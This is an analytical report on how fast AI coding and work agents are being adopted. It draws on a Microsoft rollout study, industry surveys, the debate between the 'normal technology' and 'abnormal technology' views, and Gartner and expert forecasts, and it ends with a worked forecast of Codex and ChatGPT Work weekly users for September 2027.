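In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers access to two coding agents, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. (CLI stands for command-line interface, where people control the agent by typing.) Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva followed tens of thousands of these engineers from 5 January to 29 April for *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Microsoft knew which engineers could have used Copilot CLI, so the researchers could compare those who tried it with those who didn't. They left out engineers with access to Claude Code, who already had an alternative.

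The researchers counted engineers as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use, or about half of working days. They then estimated how various characteristics changed an engineer's odds of trying the agent in a given week and of staying with it.

| Characteristic | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager used it | +216% | +66% |
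| Own manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Created two or more code changes a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |
| Used the older Copilot on over 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | −12% to −15% |

Each row compares engineers with those at the bottom of the scale, such as those with no colleagues using the agent. Changes in odds look larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If an engineer with no colleagues using the agent had a 5% chance of trying Copilot CLI in a given week, odds 216% higher would raise that chance to about 14%. If half of such engineers stayed, odds 66% higher would raise the share to 62%.

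Murphy-Hill and colleagues write that the factors behind first use differ from those behind retention, but their results show a less clear division. Use by an engineer's colleagues predicted both, though it predicted retention more weakly, and engineers who wrote more code were more likely both to start and to stay. Experience with the older Copilot, which works inside a code editor, was the only factor that made engineers more likely to start but less likely to stay. The researchers suspect that people who liked the old tool were curious about the new one but had something familiar to go back to. The difference in retention was small. If half of the other engineers stayed, about 46% of those with Copilot experience did.

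For forecasters, this means the first people to try an agent may be slightly less likely than average to keep using it, while the colleagues who copy them may be more likely to. But engineers with similar jobs tend to work together, so they may adopt an agent at the same time without influencing one another. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Two weeks is also a short test, but other evidence from the same rollout suggests that use lasted longer. The researchers took active engineers who had used either agent in the first week of January and estimated how many code changes they would have completed without an agent, based on engineers who never used one. Over the next four months, the users completed 24% more than the estimate, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check,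 the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and, as expected, found no effect.

The increase lasted four months, so most of the first users probably did not quit. But it is an average for people keen enough to start in the first week, and completed changes are a crude measure of useful work. Earlier studies of AI coding tools had mixed results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite one in which 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, and another in which an early gain from the coding tool Cursor disappeared by the third month.

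These results also come closest to testing Altman's forecast. If 24% more code counts as a material change in output, then agents had produced one among keen engineers at one software company by early 2026, slightly after the year he named.

Microsoft's choices affected adoption as much as its engineers' choices did. Soon after the study ended, the company said it would withdraw most engineers' Claude Code licences and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. Claude Code use at Microsoft would then have collapsed whether or not engineers liked it.

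### What "in production" means

Surveys put the share of firms with agents in production, meaning in regular use rather than in testing, at anything from about 11% to 67%. Most of that range could come from how the surveys define an agent and whom they ask. Take 100 invented companies, of which 69 use AI in some way:

| What counts as having an agent in production | Companies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
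| An agent that does multi-step tasks in regular use | 11 of 100 | 11% |
| The same, or a pilot | 26 of 100 | 26% |
| The same, or a chatbot that the company calls an agent | 46 of 100 | 46% |
| The same, but asking only companies that use AI | 46 of 69 | 67% |

Nobody in this example lies, and all four surveys describe the same companies.

Researchers also blur the line between pilots and regular use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as "deployed" if it is in production or in a pilot. Its survey of people who build agents, recruited mostly through conferences, meetups and a course on the subject, received 306 responses between July and October 2025. Of these, 86 (28%) clearly described a deployed system. All questions were optional, so some of the others may have skipped this one, but 28% is still low for people who build agents and go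 to events about them.

The line between agents and chatbots is just as unclear. Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot, but admit that the two overlap. In one week in June, 21.9% of ChatGPT's responses used an outside tool such as web search, while about 40% of Codex's responses used no outside tool. A company that has bought ChatGPT for its staff could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether it uses agents.

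Many surveys come from companies that sell agents or advise on installing them. Their results can overstate adoption even if they don't change any answers. These companies can most easily reach their own customers, who are more likely than other firms to have an agent. They also have a reason to define "agent" broadly, because hesitant customers who see a high adoption rate may conclude that their competitors have already bought one.

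Official surveys avoid most of this. The US Census Bureau sells no software and samples firms of all kinds. It asks about AI in general, and around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used any AI. Agents are a kind of AI, so the share of firms with agents must have been below 18%, unless firms were using agents without recognising them as AI. The 67% figure can't be right for American firms in general at that time. It could be right for large companies, which adopt AI more often but make up a small part of a survey that counts each firm once.

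The Census figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so usage records are also needed. OpenAI says 2.5 million businesses use its products, according to IT之家. But in June, fewer than one in five active users with employer accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

Pan and colleagues also found that many working agents were limited in 2025. Among the deployed agents in their survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to check their quality. About half mainly served the company's own employees. In interviews with the teams behind 20 systems, several said they started with employees because mistakes did less harm there. Daily users numbered only in the hundreds for 43% of the agents, but in the tens of thousands or more for about a quarter.

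The researchers warn against reading these percentages as estimates for all agents. The figures are also out of date, since interviews and surveys ended in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The study is more useful for explaining why agents spread slowly inside companies. Its participants named reliability as their biggest problem, and they usually dealt with it by giving the agent less freedom. An agent limited to ten steps can save plenty of time on insurance paperwork, one of the uses they described, but it is far from equivalent to a new employee.

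### Where agents have taken hold

Programmers and OpenAI's own staff use agents most heavily, and even among programmers, a minority accounts for most of the use. Outside programming, most people who use agents still seem to be trying them out. By July 2026 more than a million people were using Codex for work other than programming, but that was only about one ChatGPT user in a thousand. ChatGPT Work may have changed this since. It had 35 million users in September, but OpenAI has not said how many of them came back after a month, which would be good evidence of whether they had adopted it.

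An observer in 2025 might well have predicted that agents would spread among programmers first. Programmers already worked at a computer on clearly defined tasks, and they could run tests to check whether an agent had done the job. It is much harder to check whether an agent has chosen the best flight or written a fair summary of a contract. People could also already see from Claude Code what a coding agent could do when Codex came out.

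ChatGPT Agent attracted 4 million weekly users almost immediately after its launch, nearly seven times as many as Codex had after eight months. A forecast based on early use would have favored ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI was giving up on it by January 2026. According to 虎嗅网, many people doubted Codex when it launched. OpenAI treated it as a research project, it worked badly on Windows, and most developers considered Claude better at complicated programming.

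Use of Codex grew quickly after OpenAI changed the product. In February 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model and a desktop app for managing several agents, and in April it let Codex operate other programs on a user's computer. Weekly users rose more than sixfold between the app's release and the start of June. Anyone predicting this growth in April 2025 would have had to guess that OpenAI would keep investing in a product with few users and that its models would catch up with Anthropic's. Codex's first eight months would have looked much the same if neither had happened.

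## How should the deployment of AI agents be forecast?

People have watched the same agents spread but expect very different things from the next few years. Some think organisations will need decades to make full use of agents, while others expect agents to spread faster than any earlier technology. Most of their claims have no date or number, so a forecaster has to turn them into questions that someone can check later.

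### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the slower view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities.

They divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster research doesn't necessarily speed up the last one. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

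In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor sum up their complaint about most adoption statistics as "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't mean those people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

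That example also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI had changed a default setting, so users didn't have to change their habits.

Narayanan (2026) put more weight on reliability in *What will be left for us to work on?*. An agent that scores 70% on a test may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. The agent benchmarks his team examined gave both kinds of agent the same score. His team measured reliability separately, including how consistent agents are and whether they can tell that they have failed. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

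He also estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. An agent that did this part instantly would let engineers finish at most 1.5 times as much work, because the other two-thirds would take as long as before. The 24% increase in code changes at Microsoft is well within that limit. But Johnston and colleagues found that people also use Codex to test changes, configure systems and write documentation, so the limit may be rising.

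Large companies seem to be moving slowly, too. According to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production. Many can't show that an agent pays for itself, and companies have to log every action it takes and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester advises companies on such problems, so it has some interest in finding them. Lambert's *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) describes AI outside work as still "a rounding error in everyday life".

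### The case for faster spread

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI is deployed. A doctor, for example, can open ChatGPT without going through the committees that buy a hospital's software. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It predicts that these numbers will never be lower.

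Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Clinical decisions include more than diagnoses, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap between 12% and 76%. At least one of the surveys probably reached an unusual group of doctors.

Better evidence suggests that workers start using AI without waiting for their employers to provide it. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% weren't sure. People also get AI through products they already use, such as Google Search. Workers may find it harder to adopt agents on their own than chatbots. An employee can paste a paragraph into a chatbot, but an agent that handles invoices needs access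 to the company's accounts, which somebody has to approve.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects adoption to be "fast, but not infinitely fast". Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months after start-ups, because they had to get it through legal and security checks and persuade managers to pay for it. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said that programmers adopt AI quickly partly because they are socially close to the people who build it. This suggests that the growth of coding agents is a poor guide to how fast banks and insurers will adopt them.

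Patel went further and called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that agents should be easier to take on than people, whom companies hire all the time, because an AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and a company that has vetted one copy can take on as many as it likes. Amodei replied that slow diffusion is real and doesn't come only from the models' limitations, since even a tool as easy to set up as Claude Code has to pass a large company's checks. Earlier in the interview he had said that a model could do some of the work of integrating itself, such as rewriting an old program that gets in its way, but that someone still has to tell it to.

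If Patel is right, adoption is slow because agents aren't good enough yet, and it could speed up abruptly once they are. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect even a capable agent to spread slowly. Comparing organisations that have the same models can help separate the two explanations. Almost all of OpenAI's staff use Codex, compared with 17.3% of people with accounts through other employers. As Johnston and colleagues point out, use should be similar everywhere if capability were all that mattered. The gap therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although OpenAI's lawyers took only a few months to switch.

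The two sides are partly forecasting different things. Most of the AI Futures Project's argument depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could adopt agents quickly while the rest of the economy hardly changed. The project also expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he doubts that self-improvement would put people out of work suddenly. The two sides' forecasts for the next year or two may be closer than the titles of their essays suggest.

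### Forecasts with a number and a date

Gartner published several forecasts about agents in the summer of 2025. The largest set of expert forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the panel's first results.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Starting level | Forecast | Due |
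| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, August 2025 | Business applications with AI assistants | Not given | Most | End of 2025 |
| Gartner, August 2025 | Business applications with task-specific agents | Under 5% in 2025 | 40% | End of 2026 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Agent projects cancelled | Not given | Over 40% | End of 2027 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Business applications that include agentic AI | Under 1% in 2024 | 33% | 2028 |
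| Gartner, June 2025 | Day-to-day work decisions that agents make on their own | 0% in 2024 | At least 15% | 2028 |
| Expert panel (median), 2025 | US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025 (estimate) | 8% | 2027 |
| | | | 18% | 2030 |

Only the first forecast has come due, and the second is due in less than four weeks. Gartner does not seem to have published a count that could be used to score either one.

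Gartner (2025) defines an agent as software that can carry out complex tasks end to end, whereas an assistant depends on human input. Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had complained that many companies relabel chatbots as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agents actually do. Even a count that applied Gartner's definition strictly would measure only access, because an application can include an agent that nobody uses.

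The two forecasts about applications are also hard to reconcile. If 40% have agents by the end of 2026, then the forecast of 33% by 2028 was much too low, unless Gartner was using a stricter definition in June. The August announcement also gives the figure as both 40% and "up to 40%", and the second version would be correct for any lower share too.

Whether the forecast about cancelled projects comes true may depend on which projects are counted. Suppose companies start 100 agent projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027, and cancel half of them in the year after they start. By the end of 2027 they have cancelled 150 of the 700 projects, or 21%, which makes the forecast wrong, but it is right if only the projects started in 2025 are counted, since half of those were cancelled. Neither result would show that agents had failed, because companies could cancel half of their projects and still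 have more agents running every year.

The forecast about decisions can't be scored unless someone defines what counts as a decision. For example, spam filters were deciding which messages employees see long before 2024.

The expert panel's question is much better. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on a play-money prediction market, the outcome will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study that a panel of experts selects. The median forecasts imply that the odds of a work hour being assisted by AI will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, a little slower than the 1.6 for chatbot use among American adults. Traders on the market were less sure that the rise would be slow and gave nearly even odds that the 2027 figure would exceed 10%.

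But hours assisted may be a poor measure of agent use. Editing a report with a chatbot for an hour adds an hour, while asking an agent for the report and leaving it to work may add only two minutes, although the agent does more of the work. If agents replace chatbots, the share of assisted hours could stop growing even as AI takes over more work.

### What past predictions about AI can teach

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades predictions, had settled five predictions by September and judged that only one had come true. One of the four misses was Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce in 2025, although it contained no number to check. Another was Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. Amodei told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Either verdict is defensible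 because the prediction, as both the website and Amodei describe it, doesn't specify whose code it covered.

Todd (2026) judged company leaders less harshly in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, and most experts had expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and when they said six months, a reader should have expected six to eighteen. Todd's findings can be consistent with the Ledger's, because a prediction that comes true a year late still misses its date.

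Todd's result is about what AI can do, so it may not apply to how widely people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He predicted the technology of the following years very well but was mostly wrong about its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction about capability, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction still holds, but only just. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

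### Where consumer devices are a poor guide

An AI agent can change every few weeks, whereas a headset bought in 2016 was much the same product two years later. Within months, Codex gained a Mac app, access for non-paying users, and a Windows app. Each change could increase both the speed of adoption and the eventual number of users, which is fixed in a standard diffusion model. OpenAI could also slow adoption by tightening usage limits or raising prices. A curve fitted to Codex's first year therefore covers the adoption of several successive versions of the product.

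Adoption of a device also has a natural limit, because few people want a second smartphone, whereas a company can run as many agents as it can afford. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Penetration doesn't capture this kind of growth, since a company that goes from one agent to a thousand still counts as one adopter. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025, although the number of lawyers using AI cannot have risen nearly that much. Counting agents isn't a good alternative, because a company can give the same job to one agent or split it among twelve.

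The biggest difference may be the employer's role in deciding whether agents are used. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026) cites research by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which AI use at work was 65 percentage points higher where the employer encouraged it. Workers' sex, age, education, occupation and the suitability of their jobs for AI together explained only 12% of the variation in use. Employers may encourage AI mostly where it is useful anyway, so encouragement probably didn't cause the whole gap. But employers can also block an agent. On ChatGPT Work's Enterprise plan, administrators can cap spending and restrict which tools the agent uses, according to The Next Web.

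Adoption is harder to predict when employers decide for their workers. Suppose a million workers each have a 50% chance of getting an agent. If they decide independently, the total will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 500,000. If ten employers each decide for 100,000 workers, with the same 50% chance, the expected total is still 500,000, but about one time in six it will be 300,000 or less. Consumers buying phones copy one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent either, but a forecast for agents at work still needs a wider range than one for phones.

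### A worked forecast for September 2027

A forecaster should first define the outcome. In this example, it is the number of people who use Codex or ChatGPT Work each week, as OpenAI counts them, on 29 September 2027. A year earlier, the number was 35 million. The count covers people, not paying customers or the number of agents they run. If OpenAI starts including another product in the count, such as dots, the forecaster should subtract that product's users or withdraw the forecast.

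The next step is to find several similar cases and see what would happen if Codex and ChatGPT Work followed each of them for a year:

| Similar case | What happened | Weekly users in September 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent after its launch | Lost over three-quarters of its users within months | Under 9 million |
| American firms' use of AI from August 2024 | Roughly doubled in 15 months | About 60 million |
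| ChatGPT's weekly users from late 2024 | More than tripled in a year | About 120 million |
| Anthropic's revenue from 2023 to 2025 | Grew about tenfold a year | 350 million |

None of these cases is a close match. Revenue can grow without new customers if existing ones spend more, and three of the four cases are successes. But the cases give a forecaster who has only heard about ChatGPT's growth a reason to take the possibility of a fall seriously, and show how unusual another year of tenfold growth would be.

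It is tempting to fit a curve to the agents' own users instead. OpenAI counted 10 million on 21 July and 35 million exactly ten weeks later. A low ceiling might be 100 million, roughly the number of people who pay for ChatGPT, and a high one 1.2 billion, everyone who uses it each week. With the low ceiling, the odds of adoption rose from 10/90 to 35/65, or 4.8-fold in ten weeks. With the high ceiling they rose from 10/1,190 to 35/1,165, or 3.6-fold. If the odds keep growing at those rates, the curves give:

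| Date | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2026 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 25 August 2026 | 20 million | 19 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 35 million | 35 million |
| 8 December 2026 | 72 million | 116 million |
| 29 March 2027 | 97 million | 537 million |
| 29 September 2027 | 100 million | 1,150 million |

Both curves fit OpenAI's count of about 20 million in August, but a year after the last data point, one is more than eleven times as high as the other. Both may be too high, because the launch of ChatGPT Work and the renewed usage allowances probably inflated the summer's growth. A logistic curve also can't represent a decline like ChatGPT Agent's.

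A forecaster can replace the guess about the ceiling with smaller guesses about separate steps. Here access means being able to use an agent, and trial means having used one at least once:

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with access | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Share who have tried an agent | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those who use one in a given week | 25% | 40% | 50% |
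| Weekly users | 10 million | 96 million | 300 million |

In the low case, OpenAI reserves its agents for paying customers, and most of those who try one stop using it, as happened with ChatGPT Agent. In the high case, half of ChatGPT's users try an agent, and half of those keep using it weekly. These percentages are judgments, but new evidence can correct each one separately. For example, a survey could raise the estimate of how many people try an agent without changing the estimate of how many keep using it.

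Together with the similar cases, these figures suggest a median of about 90 million and an 80% range of 10 million to 300 million. The top of the range is 30 times the bottom, which is reasonable for a product whose count more than tripled in ten weeks. The three steps probably aren't independent, because an unreliable agent would put off both newcomers and existing users. If they were independent, all three would be unlikely to come out low, and the range could be narrower.

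Forecasters should also ask one another for reasons, because people who give the same forecast for opposite reasons will react differently to the same news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects but disagreed deeply about why. Some pointed to a bubble, while others expected agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff.

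Forecasting how much work agents do requires a fourth step, estimating the share of work that users delegate. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 800 have access to an agent, 320 try it and 160 keep using it. If those 160 hand over a tenth of their work, the agent does 1.6% of the company's work. If they hand over 40%, it does 6.4%, with the same number of users. The two sides of the dispute could therefore agree on next year's user count and still disagree about how much work agents will do.

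### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

It is easy to explain away bad news after it arrives, so the forecaster should write down beforehand which results would matter and by how much. For the example, the list might look like this:

| New evidence | Change to the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Over half of those who first used ChatGPT Work in July 2026 still use it weekly in January | Raise the median to 150 million |
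| Under a quarter of them do | Cut the median to 30 million |
| OpenAI reserves its agents for paying customers | Cut the top of the range to 150 million |
| The count is below 60 million at the end of March | Drop both curves and cut the median to 50 million |
| OpenAI changes what counts as an active user | Convert the old figures or withdraw the forecast |

OpenAI may never publish the retention figure, but a survey that asks the same people twice could replace it. The March count is more likely to be published, and it would test both curves, since even the lower one gives 97 million for that month.

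According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI and Google now sell assistants that are meant to do this, and the period ends in a few weeks. The result would be hard to judge, because "works" could mean completing most errands or nearly all of them. A clearer test would have new users give an assistant 100 everyday errands and require it to complete at least 90 without correction.
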